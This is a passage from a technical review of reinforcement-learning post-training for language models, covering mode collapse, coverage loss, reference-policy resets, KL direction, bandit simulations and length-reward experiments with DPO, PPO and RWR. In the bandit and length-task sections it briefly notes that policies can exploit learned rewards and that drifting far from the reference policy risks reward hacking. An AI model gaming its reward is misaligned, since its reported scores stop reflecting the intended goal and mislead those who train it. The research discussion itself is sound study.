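r(z) + β · log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

A good response 1,000 times rarer than the anchor receives the anchor's reward plus β · ln 1000. The added term exactly offsets the response's rarity, so the target distribution gives every good response the same probability.

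In one test, the researchers trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with both counted as correct. With ordinary rewards, all but one run collapsed onto a single answer, usually the one the base model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often.

Gains on realistic tasks were smaller. On open-ended chat, MARA scored 1.45 with the usual penalty and 1.60 with the forward one under a reward model not used in training, while GRPO scored 1.32. MARA produced 4.14 and 4.62 functionally distinct answers per prompt, respectively, compared with 3.96 for GRPO. The standard errors are about 0.25, so the smaller difference could be noise, and a diversity measure based on meaning did not improve. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-reward molecules than the standard method.

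MARA aims to spread probability over good responses, not to find the best one. If the threshold is 0.85, responses with rewards of 0.9 and 1.0 get equal probability. If only one response meets the threshold, that response is its own anchor and its reward does not change. MARA also cannot give a bonus to a response that the policy never samples.

### How reward can rise while the best response disappears

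The target describes only the end of training. Without a KL penalty, there is no unique target, because every policy that produces only top-reward responses is equally good. The path of training then determines which of those responses the final policy still produces. *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on learning from human feedback, notes that reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL only when the penalty is part of the objective.

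In this example, three responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and probabilities of 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20, so the average reward is 0.725. As before, each response has an independent logit. The exact policy gradient moves each logit by the response's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. One step with a learning rate of 1 has the following effect.

| Response | Reward | Probability before | Logit step | Probability after |
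|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.050 | +0.014 | 0.047 |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.750 | +0.131 | 0.793 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.200 | −0.145 | 0.160 |

The average reward rises to 0.760, but the best response becomes less likely. Although it has the largest advantage (0.275, against 0.175 for the good response), it is 15 times rarer than the good response, so its logit rises only about a tenth as much. Lowering the bad response's probability doesn't help the best response, because the good response gains more probability than the bad one loses.

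If training continues in this way, the probability of the best response falls to about 1.4% after about 200 steps, when the average reward is about 0.90. It starts to recover only when the bad response has nearly vanished, because the good response's reward is then barely above the average. The best response takes more than 800 steps to become the most common one.

Sinha, Elango and Liu give the general rule in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. Under exact gradients and no penalty, the log-odds of outcome i over outcome j change at the rate

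p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a its advantage. The paper's abstract instead describes the change as linear in the reward difference. That would be much better for a rare peak, since the best response would then gain on every other response throughout training. The theorem does not support this description, and the three-response example contradicts it.

The rule also implies that when two outcomes are equally good and both are better than average, the more common one increases its lead. Sinha and colleagues illustrate this on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but eventually went to the first almost every time.

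The claim that this collapse is inevitable is too strong. Once every response the policy produces has the same reward, all advantages are zero and the exact gradient vanishes. With a KL penalty, the ratio eventually returns to its value under the reference policy, though this may take a long time.

The proposed remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's frequency in the sampled group. This cancels the factor p, so the final probabilities are proportional to the rewards. In the three-response example, the best response would end at 53% and the good one at 47%.

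On HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have many valid answers, this change let a trained Gemma-3 4B model produce a larger share of the valid answers: 44% instead of 16% on causal graphs, 90% instead of 32% on 3D structures and 61% instead of 10% on Boolean expressions. The result depends on having enough samples to estimate frequencies. With groups of four samples, the share on causal graphs was only 18%.

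Probabilities proportional to reward are a poor target when the aim is to produce the single best response among many mediocre ones. If one response has reward 1 and a thousand others have reward 0.5, the best one gets only 0.2% of the probability.

### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* how severe the loss of the best response can be. They measure this loss with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1/(probability of an optimal response). The coefficient is the average number of samples needed to see one optimal response, so smaller is better.

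The example has a single prompt. The best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, so the coverage coefficient starts at 6. A second response has reward 1 − 3ε and probability 1/3, for some small ε. At least 1/ε worthless responses share the remaining half of the probability.

REINFORCE trains on this problem with exact gradients and a learning rate of at most 1/5. The coverage coefficient must rise above e^(1/(4√ε))/7 before the average reward can settle within ε of the maximum. The average reward increases the whole time that coverage is getting worse. With ε = 0.0001, the probability of the best response falls below one in 10 billion before the reward settles, and training needs at least 57 billion steps.

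A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. To come within ε of the maximum, the policy must produce the best response at least twice as often as the second one. It starts out producing the best response half as often, so the odds must rise by a factor of at least 4. By the log-odds formula, this requires 3ε/β to be at least ln 4, so the penalty must be very weak. A penalty that weak pulls the policy back significantly only after the best response has become extremely rare.

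The theorem is less worrying for average reward than for coverage. With ε = 0.0001, the second response has a reward only 0.0003 lower than the best one, a difference that a learned reward model could hardly detect. The result matters more if the best response has value that the reward barely reflects, or if the gap is larger, as in the three-response example.

This kind of collapse also doesn't apply directly to tasks where answers are only right or wrong. On a single prompt, the average reward is then the probability of a correct answer, so the reward can't rise while that probability falls. A similar loss could still occur across prompts, if training on easy prompts makes correct answers to hard ones rarer. Training can also make some correct answers more likely and others rarer, a loss of diversity that researchers study in trained reasoning models.

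Maximum likelihood works well on this example. Among 16 samples from the base model, at least one is the best response about 95% of the time. A model that perfectly copied the best-of-16 winners would be within 0.0001 of the maximum reward after a single round, provided that the top two responses had distinguishable rewards. REINFORCE does worse here, even though the best response is common under the base model.

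### Resetting the reference policy

Huang and colleagues show that developers can prevent the collapse by updating the reference policy during training. Each round sets the reference to the current policy and then trains with a strong penalty towards it. If every round reached its target exactly, t rounds would produce a policy proportional to

π_base(y) · exp(t · r(y)/β)

This is the same target as a single round with penalty β/t. The reward lead that a rare response needs therefore falls from β · ln k to (β/t) · ln k, even though the penalty within each round is still β.

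An exact round multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, so the best response always becomes more likely. In the three-response example, one exact round with β = 1 raises the best response's probability from 5% to 6.2% and the average reward from 0.725 to 0.824.

Real training approximates each round with a limited number of gradient steps. The first step is the same as REINFORCE without a KL penalty, because the gradient of the KL term is zero when the policy equals its reference. Resetting the reference after every step would therefore be the same as training without the penalty. Huang and colleagues note that 1 to 4 steps per round are common in practice and recommend solving each round more fully.

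On an easier version of the example, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and a best response that starts at a probability of 1/16, REINFORCE with a fixed reference took 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. Resetting the reference every 100 steps reduced this to 2,911, and resetting it every 10 steps reduced it to 520. The runs with resets used β ≈ 1.28. With that β and a fixed reference, the best response would need a reward lead of 2.14 to overtake the second-best. Its lead is only 0.2, so it needs 11 exact rounds. This is one constructed problem, chosen to make the collapse visible, and the speed-up on language models may be quite different.

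The theory guarantees that over 100 rounds, for at least 79% of prompts, the policy always produces an optimal response at least half as often as the base model did. After T rounds, the average reward is within β · ln(2C)/T of the maximum, where C is the base model's coverage coefficient. The guarantee requires each round to end very close to its target. With C = 6 and 100 rounds, the allowed KL is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

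Huang and colleagues also bound the number of samples and gradient steps that simplified versions of PPO and other methods need. For PPO without clipping, these bounds grow in proportion to C, so they are useless if the base model produces an optimal response once in a billion attempts. The bounds on gradient steps assume that training changes only a linear layer on top of fixed features, and the theory treats a whole response as a single choice rather than a sequence of tokens.

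Some developers, including the team behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, already use resets. Online DPO, which trains on fresh pairs, usually keeps the original reference. Huang and colleagues argue that it is prone to the same collapse because it has the same optimum as the penalised objective, but their theorem covers only REINFORCE.

### Conditions for reaching a rare peak

These results complicate the claim that mode-seeking methods have the advantage when the reward peak is rare. A policy-gradient update raises responses that are already common and better than average, so reinforcement learning reaches a rare peak only under further conditions:

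- **The target favours the peak.** Its lead in reward has to exceed β · ln k, or the developer has to lower that threshold with resets.
- **The current policy keeps producing it.** Good coverage in the reference policy is not enough. In the three-response example, a batch of 64 samples contains the best response 96% of the time at the start but only 59% of the time at its lowest point.
- **No common response is nearly as good, or something offsets its head start.** Resets with enough steps per round can do this, as can a bonus for rarity. Shared parameters can too, if common responses teach a rule that also applies to the rare ones.
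- **Training lasts long enough.** With one correct response, one wrong one and a learning rate of 1, exact gradients take about 500 steps to raise the correct response from 1 in 1,000 to one half. From 1 in a million, they take about 500,000.

Best-of-N distillation also needs the best response to appear in its samples, but a common near-best response hinders it much less than it hinders reinforcement learning, because distillation selects the highest-reward response in each group however small its lead. In the three-response example, one round with N = 16 raises the probability of the best response from 5% to 56%, while REINFORCE at first lowers it. A single round can raise this probability at most N-fold, so if the best response is much rarer and has no close competitor, reinforcement learning can raise it much further by continuing to sample from the improved policy.

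## Simulated problems where the reward is known

The calculations so far used exact gradients and a handful of responses. Small simulations add random sampling, a standard optimiser and a neural network, while the experimenter still knows the reward of every response. Tajwar and colleagues built such a simulation to test their claim, using two reward functions that differ only in where the peak lies under the reference policy. Methods with a negative gradient did better in both cases, but their advantage was smaller when the peak lay where the reference policy puts more of its probability.

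### A bandit with two reward peaks

The problem is a bandit, meaning that the policy acts once, receives a reward and is done. The prompt is one of 100 tokens, numbered 0 to 99, and a response is a sequence of ten such tokens. Each token a in the response earns a reward under one of two functions:

R1(a) = exp(−((a − 70)/10)²)

R2(a) = exp(−((a − 20)/10)²)

A response's reward is the average reward of its ten tokens. Both functions reach 1 at the peak and fall to 0.37 ten tokens away and 0.02 twenty tokens away. The prompt has no effect on the reward.

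The researchers built the reference policy from 10,000 draws from a Cauchy distribution (bell-shaped, with very heavy tails) with location −0.7 and scale 0.4. They clipped the draws to the interval from −1 to 1, divided the interval into 100 equal bins and used the share of draws in each bin as the probability of the corresponding token. They then trained a transformer with 0.9 million parameters to match this distribution, and every method started from that model. Best-of-N used N = 10. Each experiment used five random seeds and the best of ten learning rates.

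Under the Cauchy formula, token 70, the R1 peak, has a probability of about 0.18%, roughly one-eighth of token 20's 1.5%. About 37% of the draws fall outside the interval and are clipped to the two end tokens, which brings the probability of token 0 alone to about 31%. The table shows how these probabilities affect sampling, assuming the ten tokens of a reference response are independent.

| Calculated quantity | R1 | R2 |
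|---|---|---|
| Probability of the peak token | 0.18% | 1.5% |
| Probability of a token within ten of the peak | 4% | 29% |
| Average reward of a reference response | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average reward of the best of 10 responses | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| The same, if a response is a single token | 0.28 | 0.87 |

R1 is a rare-peak problem at the level of individual tokens. A batch of a few thousand tokens contains several copies of token 70, so a learner can find it. But ten copies of token 70 in a row have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁸, and ten copies of token 20 about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, so no method ever samples either of these complete responses. The problem is still learnable because the reward is an average, so a response with one good token scores higher than a response with none, and a policy can improve one position at a time. If only a perfect sequence earned a reward, both versions of the problem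 would be unsampled cases.

### Training on a fixed dataset

The offline experiment compared four methods on responses from the reference policy: best-of-N distillation, RWR, IPO, and best-of-N with an added term that lowers the log-likelihood of the nine losing responses. On R1, IPO reached a clearly better trade-off between reward and KL from the reference policy than best-of-N or RWR. On R2, IPO was still ahead, but its lead over RWR, the better of the two maximum-likelihood methods, was smaller. The added term substantially improved best-of-N on both rewards and brought it close to IPO.

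The evidence for the conditional claim is therefore the size of the gap. Moving the reward peak to a region more likely under the reference model made the negative gradient less useful, but the negative gradient was still needed in the ten-token problem.

Tajwar and colleagues also ran a version in which each response is a single token, and best-of-N beat IPO on R2. They suggest that maximum likelihood does well enough when the space of responses is so small. The calculated rewards suggest a more specific reason. With one token, the best of ten samples already has an average reward of 0.87 on R2, so a model that copies the winners is close to the optimum. With ten tokens, whole responses are selected, and the winner usually has several bad tokens along with its good ones. Its average reward is only 0.42, and a model that copies the winners can't do better than that.

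In the ten-token version of R2, the peak token is moderately common, but the best responses available for imitation are still far from the peak, so this is not a clean case of overlap. In the one-token version, the best responses are close to the peak, and maximum likelihood performs better. The one-token result fits the conditional claim better than the ten-token comparison does, although the paper mentions it only in passing and gives no figures.

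IPO can produce responses with higher reward than the winners in its data because it learns from the differences between winners and losers. The experiments used τ = 0.05, which sets the target gap between the log-ratios of winner and loser at 10. Reaching this gap multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by about 22,000. If the two responses differ mainly at one position, where the winner has token 70 and the loser has token 0, most of this factor falls on those two tokens, which is enough to make token 70 more than a hundred times as likely as token 0 at that position. By contrast, one round of best-of-10 can raise the probability of a response at most tenfold. IPO benefits here because the reward adds up over tokens, so even a pair of mediocre responses can show which token is better.

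Without a safeguard, the push-down term could drive the loss to minus infinity, so the researchers applied it only to losing responses whose probability was above a threshold. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that this instability arises because a negative term on samples from another policy rewards the model for being as far as possible from that policy, which drives logits towards minus infinity. On-policy training limits this effect because responses the model has stopped producing no longer appear in the samples, whereas a fixed dataset keeps presenting the same bad responses.

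### Fresh samples

Another set of runs used on-policy best-of-N and varied how often the model generated new data, with the total amount of data fixed. On both rewards, the model learned faster from small, frequent batches than from large, infrequent ones. Training on stale samples slowed learning considerably on R1 but much less on R2, as the conditional claim predicts for on-policy sampling.

Reusing samples had a less regular effect. With on-policy RWR, taking more gradient steps per batch generally slowed convergence, but learning was faster with five steps than with two, and with ten than with seven. Some of this may be noise, since there were only five seeds.

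Tajwar and colleagues report final rewards for R1 only, along with running times on the same processor.

| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Reward on R1 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO | no | yes | 0.82 | 1.7 |
| On-policy RWR | yes | no | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| PPO | yes | yes | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| On-policy IPO | yes | yes | 0.92 | 0.12 |

All four policies ended near the peak. A response earns a reward of 0.92 if every token is about three places from 70, and 0.82 if every token is about four and a half places away.

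On-policy RWR scored 0.06 higher than offline IPO, even though its loss has no term that lowers a response's probability. This lead is not firm, since the reported error on the offline figure is 0.04. Still, it is a reason not to treat the negative gradient as the main ingredient when the reward peak is rare under the reference model. A maximum-likelihood loss trained on fresh samples came within 0.04 of the best methods.

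On-policy IPO also learned faster than offline IPO on R2 and ended with a higher reward, so fresh samples helped even where the reference policy covers the peak better.

### How hard to push down

The offline results might suggest that a stronger negative gradient is always better. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, varied its strength directly. Their method trains a policy π on samples from a behaviour policy μ, for example an older version of the same model, by maximising

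E[(r(y) − V) · log π(y)], with y sampled from μ

The baseline V sets the balance between positive and negative examples. If rewards are 0 or 1, V = 0 means supervised training on the successes, and V = 1 means the model only learns to avoid failures. On fresh samples the baseline cancels out on average, but here it determines which model training converges to.

For a policy with independent logits, Arnal and colleagues prove that the tipping point is the average reward under μ. As long as V is below it, training ends at

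π(y) = max(μ(y) · (r(y) − V) − c, 0) / (average reward − V)

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The final policy never has a lower average reward than μ. As V rises, fewer responses survive. When V reaches the average reward, usually only one is left: the response with the largest value of μ(y) · (r(y) − V). That response has to be common as well as good.

A test of this used a bandit with 100 actions and random rewards between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy had an average reward of 0.54. It chose its most common action about 9.5% of the time and its rarest about five times in a million. Raising V towards 0.54 generally improved the final reward, but no run got above about 0.89, although the best action had a reward of 0.999. At V = 0.54 the policy collapsed onto a single action.

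The lost actions matter once training continues. In a further experiment, the researchers ran 40 rounds of 500 steps and replaced the behaviour policy with the latest policy after each round. When the baseline V was below the average reward, the policy kept improving, but when V was at or above it, the policy stayed stuck on the action it had chosen in the first round. Baselines only slightly below the threshold, at 0.525 and 0.54, also led to less final reward than baselines of 0.5 or lower. A very low baseline, however, slows learning.

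We can apply the formula to the earlier example of a rare peak, where a bad, a fair and a best response have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The average reward is 0.11.

| Baseline V | Bad | Fair | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best response disappears once V exceeds about 0.043, well below the general tipping point of 0.11. As with DPO, stronger pressure against the bad response mainly helps the fair one. When V = 0 and new samples are drawn each round, the ratio of the best response to the fair one doubles every round, and the best response overtakes the fair one in the fourth.

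This seems to conflict with the benefit that Tajwar and colleagues found from pushing losing responses down offline, but the set-ups differ in two ways. IPO stops pushing at its target gap, and the extra term in best-of-N stops at its threshold. With V equal to the average reward, nothing stops the push, and the logits keep drifting apart for as long as training lasts. A method can also build a good response from good tokens in the ten-token bandit, whereas the 100 actions of Arnal and colleagues share no parts.

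Lowering the baseline V by δ adds δ · E[log π(y)] to the objective, which is a maximum likelihood term on the samples from μ. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes the method as REINFORCE plus a term that imitates an older policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) adds that the imitation term keeps the policy near responses that the data cover, which protects it from overestimating the reward of responses outside the data. Maximum likelihood and a negative gradient can therefore be mixed in different proportions, and with stale data a mixture works better than a strong negative gradient alone.

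The tipping point also appeared in language models. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, refreshing the behaviour policy every 250 steps. When the baseline was the average reward of each prompt's samples, all seven runs collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training stable.

### The direction of the divergence on its own

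None of these experiments isolates the difference between forward and reverse KL, because the methods also differ in their data and their weights. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) compared the two divergences with the same target on several small reinforcement-learning problems. The target gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature), where Q is the total future reward the action leads to on average.

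The reverse-KL and forward-KL losses differed clearly when actions were continuous. In one problem the policy chose a number between −1 and 1, and the reward had a peak of height 1 at −0.5 and a peak of height 1.5 at 0.5. The policy was a single bell curve, so it could not cover both peaks without covering the gap between them. The reverse-KL loss had two local minima, so training can settle on the lower peak. The forward-KL loss had only one minimum, but at higher temperatures it moved towards the low-reward gap between the peaks.

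A two-state problem called Switch-Stay tested whether each method could learn to take an immediate loss for a larger long-term reward. Staying in the first state gives a reward of 1 per step and staying in the second gives 2, but moving from the first to the second gives −1. With future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, staying in the first state yields 10 in total, while switching to the second and staying there yields 17. Reverse KL converged slightly faster and usually ended closer to the best policy, though at temperature zero it sometimes stopped at a poor one. Estimating each update from only ten sampled actions made the results of reverse KL much more variable but hardly affected forward KL.

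These differences mostly disappeared when the policy chose from a finite list of actions. In the discrete version of Switch-Stay, Chan and colleagues found no significant difference between the divergences. In a maze with a nearby exit worth 1,000 and a distant one worth 100,000, forward KL explored more than reverse KL with continuous actions, but the two behaved very similarly with discrete ones. On eight standard benchmarks with discrete actions, there was almost no difference between them.

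A language model also picks each token from a finite list, so the discrete results are the relevant ones. They suggest that reverse KL has no general advantage when both divergences have the same target and comparable samples. But they do not cover the rare-peak case, because the policies did not start from a reference model that made the best action unlikely.

Chan and colleagues' theory does favour reverse KL in one respect. Lowering reverse KL, averaged over the states the new policy visits, always improves the policy's expected reward plus its entropy bonus, whereas lowering forward KL can make the policy worse. Suppose the target picks a good action 90% of the time and a bad action 10% of the time, and the current policy picks the bad action once in 10 billion tries. Switching to a policy that picks the bad action 90% of the time lowers forward KL from 1.98 to 1.76, because forward KL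 heavily penalises the old policy for almost never picking an action that the target picks 10% of the time. Reverse KL rises from 0.11 to 1.76. The example needs an extreme starting policy, and in the experiments lowering forward KL usually did improve the policy.

### When the model cannot represent the target

The transformer in the two-peak bandit could in principle learn any of the target policies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which the model can't learn every target policy. Responses are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a response is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the starting model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The trained model is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first token when choosing the last.

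The natural target is again the starting model with its wrong answers removed. Maximum likelihood training on unlimited correct samples would minimise forward KL to that target. The bigram model that minimises it is right only about 39% of the time, barely more than at the start. Its training data contain matching pairs of every kind, but it must complete each pair from the middle token alone, which doesn't determine which pair it is.

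KL-regularised reinforcement learning found a way around the problem. The table shows the trained policy's favourite sequences for several strengths of the penalty.

| β | Most common sequences |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

At β = 0.2, the model has learned to repeat the previous token, a rule that a bigram model can follow and that always gives a correct answer. With a weaker penalty, it produces almost only 000. Its accuracy is then close to 100%, but it almost never produces six of the nine correct sequences, which make up about 49% of the target.

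Reinforcement learning is much better if the goal is a single correct answer, but its collapsed policy is a poor result if the goal is a varied set of correct answers. The bigram model could have come much closer to the target. The collapsed policy's total variation distance from the target is 0.67, compared with 0.37 for the closest bigram model found, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

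Correct answers are common under the starting model (35%), so this is an overlap case, and under the conditional claim offline maximum likelihood should do well. It fails because the bigram model is too simple. Mode-seeking training can therefore have an advantage for reasons other than the location of the peak. A large language model is far less restricted than a bigram model, but it may still be unable to match some targets exactly.

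Limited capacity does not explain all of the collapse, either. When the last token could depend on both earlier ones, the model could represent the target, yet training from the starting model with a small β still collapsed. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. With a small β, the early gradient favors accuracy so strongly that the policy concentrates on a few sequences before it gets near the target.

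### What the bandit leaves out

In the two-peak bandit, R1 and R2 have the same shape, maximum and reference policy, so a difference between their results must come from where the peak lies. Because the reward is known exactly, reward-model errors can't explain the difference either. But the experiment tests only two peak positions, so it can't show whether the benefit of a negative gradient grows steadily as the peak becomes less likely under the reference policy, or shrinks again once samples near the peak run out.

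An exact reward also makes it safe to move far from the reference policy. In the offline runs, the methods with a negative gradient ended at larger KL values, and the bandit problem added no penalty for this beyond what their own loss imposed. With a learned reward, moving that far could lead to reward hacking.

Finally, the tokens are arbitrary numbers. The model has not learned from earlier training that 68 resembles 70, whereas a language model has already learned that "brief" and "concise" are related. The bandit's transformer does share parameters across prompts, and its results hint at the effects of that sharing. When Tajwar and colleagues trained it contrastively on a few prompts, preferred responses became more likely and rejected ones less likely. With more prompts, the preferred responses also became less likely, and the probability moved to responses that were not in the data.

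## Language models trained on length rewards

In the bandit, every method could use the exact reward, but developers who train language models usually have only a learned one, which a policy can exploit. Tajwar and colleagues chose response length for their first language-model tests because a simple rule gives the true reward of any response. They could label pairs with the rule, fit a reward model to the labels, and train a policy on the reward model while tracking the true reward. The policy was Pythia-1.4B, the reward model was Pythia-410M, and sampled responses were limited to 256 tokens.

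### Three tasks and a missing fourth

In the Min Length task, the shorter response in each pair wins, so the best possible response is an empty one. The reference policy rarely generates anything close to that. In the Mode Length task, the response closer to 203 tokens, the average length in the dataset, wins, and the reference policy often generates responses near that length.

Skew Length uses the same rule as Min Length but different data. The researchers cut about 95% of the responses to lengths drawn from an exponential distribution, which makes short lengths the most common, and took the other 5% from the reference policy unchanged. The dataset therefore contains many responses near the reward peak that the reference policy would seldom produce.

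| | Data resemble the reference policy's responses | Data differ from the reference policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward peak overlaps with the reference policy** | Mode Length | not tested |
| **Reward peak is rare under the reference policy** | Min Length | Skew Length |

The untested combination would have a target of about 203 tokens and a dataset of mostly very short responses. In Mode Length, the reference policy and the data both cover the reward peak, and both help maximum likelihood. Without testing the missing combination, we can't tell whether the reference policy's coverage is enough on its own. It may well not be, since Pref-FT on short responses would pull the model away from a peak it already reaches.

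### What the methods achieved

On a fixed dataset, DPO did much better than Pref-FT and offline RWR on Min Length and Skew Length, but all three performed about the same on Mode Length. The conditional claim predicts this pattern.

Pref-FT could achieve little on Min Length. If response lengths lie between 0 and 256 tokens and average 203, the shorter of two random responses averages at least 203²/256, or about 161 tokens. A model that copied the winners perfectly would therefore average about 161 tokens or more, whereas offline DPO got down to a single token.

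Pref-FT has much better training examples on Skew Length. If the researchers shortened each response independently, both responses in a pair have ordinary length only 0.25% of the time, so nearly every winner is short. But Pref-FT still trains the model to imitate the typical winner, and the shorter of two draws from an exponential distribution is on average half as long as a single draw. DPO can keep shortening responses towards zero length.

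Tajwar and colleagues give final lengths for four methods, with the spread in brackets, and the running time on one graphics processor.

| Method | Min Length: tokens | Hours | Skew Length: tokens | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.0 (0.0) | 1.3 | 11.8 (14.0) | 0.12 |
| PPO | 20.5 (25.4) | 4.84 | 15.8 (11.1) | 7.26 |
| On-policy RWR | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.5 | 15.8 (9.3) | 15.5 |
| On-policy DPO | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.4 | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.4 |

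On Min Length, fresh samples made DPO about three times faster but did not change its final result. On-policy RWR also had fresh samples but finished far behind offline DPO, so the negative gradient seems to matter more than fresh samples on this task. The bandit result was the reverse, with on-policy RWR finishing slightly ahead of offline IPO. The Min Length comparison is confounded, however, because RWR and PPO depend on a learned reward model, unlike offline DPO, and PPO also had an adaptive KL penalty.

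The Skew Length results don't support a ranking of the first three methods. Their averages differ by 4 tokens, and their spreads are between 9 and 14. Only on-policy DPO stands out, because it reached an empty response with no reported variation.

The two tasks share a reward rule and a reference policy, so differences between them come from the data. On-policy RWR ended at 65.5 tokens on Min Length and 15.8 on Skew Length. It uses the preference data only through the reward model, so one plausible reason is that the Skew Length reward model had learned from many more short responses. Offline DPO showed the opposite pattern, with 1.0 token on Min Length and 11.8 on Skew Length. These gaps are noisy, and the researchers did not study how reward-model quality affects results. Still, the gaps suggest that results on a rare peak depend on which responses the dataset covers as well as on where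 the peak lies.

The benefit of fresher samples also depended on where the reward peaked. On Min Length, PPO shortened its responses faster when it collected small batches often than when it collected large batches that went stale. On Skew Length, the gaps in learned reward were even larger. On Mode Length, batch size made no significant difference, apart from some instability in the runs with the freshest samples.

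### A target that no method can overshoot

Min Length and Skew Length give the highest reward at the lower limit of response length, zero tokens, so a method that keeps shortening its responses gets the maximum reward. The same method would fail if the target were 40 tokens, because it would go past it. None of the three tasks gives the highest reward to a mid-range length that is rare under the reference model, which would require a method to change response length a lot and then stop.

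The tasks also differ in the shape of their reward, not just the position of its peak. Min Length has a one-sided rule, so shorter always wins, while Mode Length has a two-sided rule, so 190 tokens beats both 150 and 230. A contrastive method can extrapolate in a single direction under the first rule but not under the second. The bandit avoided this problem because its reward had the same shape for both peaks. The equivalent here would be to keep the two-sided rule and move its target from 203 tokens to, say, 60.

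Equal performance on Mode Length is also weak evidence that maximum likelihood is good enough for that task. The reference policy's average length is already close to the target, so a method can improve only by making response lengths less variable, and one that changes little will look as good as the rest. The result does show that DPO does little harm on this task, but testing whether Pref-FT can match the other methods requires a task where high-reward responses are common and there are also many poor ones to remove.

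A later experiment shows how far DPO can overshoot. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses with a controlled number of bold section headings. They compared DPO with supervised training on the chosen responses alone, which is the same as Pref-FT.

| Training | Bold sections per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Pref-FT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
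| Pref-FT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections paired with 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

DPO on pairs that preferred three sections over two produced a model that turned nearly every word into a heading. Geng and colleagues count more sections as better, so by their measure this is a success, and it shows that a contrastive method can go far beyond the best response in its data. The controls show that this isn't a general effect of DPO, since pairs with equal section counts changed almost nothing and reversed pairs lowered the count.

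The same results would look very different if the reward peaked at six sections, about what the model wrote before training. Three sections would still be better than two, so every label would stay the same. The length tasks don't include this combination, where the reward peak overlaps with the reference policy but the data do not. Pref-FT would end 1.6 sections from the target on average, and DPO 75. Skipping the training would be better than using either method.

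If the goal were 20 sections, the labels would again be the same, but the untrained model would be 14 sections short and the DPO model 61 sections over. When the reward peaks at a rare value in the middle of the range, offline DPO could therefore leave the model further from the target than it started. A developer who can measure the true reward could stop training earlier or use a larger β, and IPO's fixed target gap might also help. Fresh pairs would also correct the overshoot if the judge scored them against the target. A reward model fitted only to responses with two or three sections would probably keep rewarding additional sections past 20.

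Maximum likelihood can overshoot too. Training on responses with nine sections gave 24.6 sections, although a model that matched the data perfectly would produce nine. The stopping points calculated for independent logits are therefore only a rough guide to what a real model does.

### Rare behaviours with no partial credit

Length is also an unusually easy feature to learn, because the same rule applies to every prompt and every token removed earns more reward. Later controlled tasks lack both properties and vary how often the model produces the rewarded behaviour before training.

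In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for writing one particular movie quote. They first fine-tuned some copies of each model to make the quote more likely and others to make it less likely, then ran the same reinforcement learning on all the copies.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
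| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quote made more likely | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quote made more likely | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, quote made more likely | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The pattern also holds between two versions of the same model, which share a size and family. Training easily reinforced a quote that the model wrote a few percent of the time, but a quote that never appeared in 10,000 samples stayed at zero.

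Partial credit improved the results. When the reward depended on the number of edits between the response and the quote, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. On a competition mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 3.9% and reached 10.2% with a right-or-wrong reward, but 92.2% when a judge also gave credit for correct intermediate steps. These results suggest that Min Length, which gives partial credit for every token removed, is a mild version of the rare-peak case.

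A starting probability doesn't determine the result by itself. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% on the quote, similar to the starting rate on the mathematics problem, and learned the quote almost perfectly from an all-or-nothing reward.

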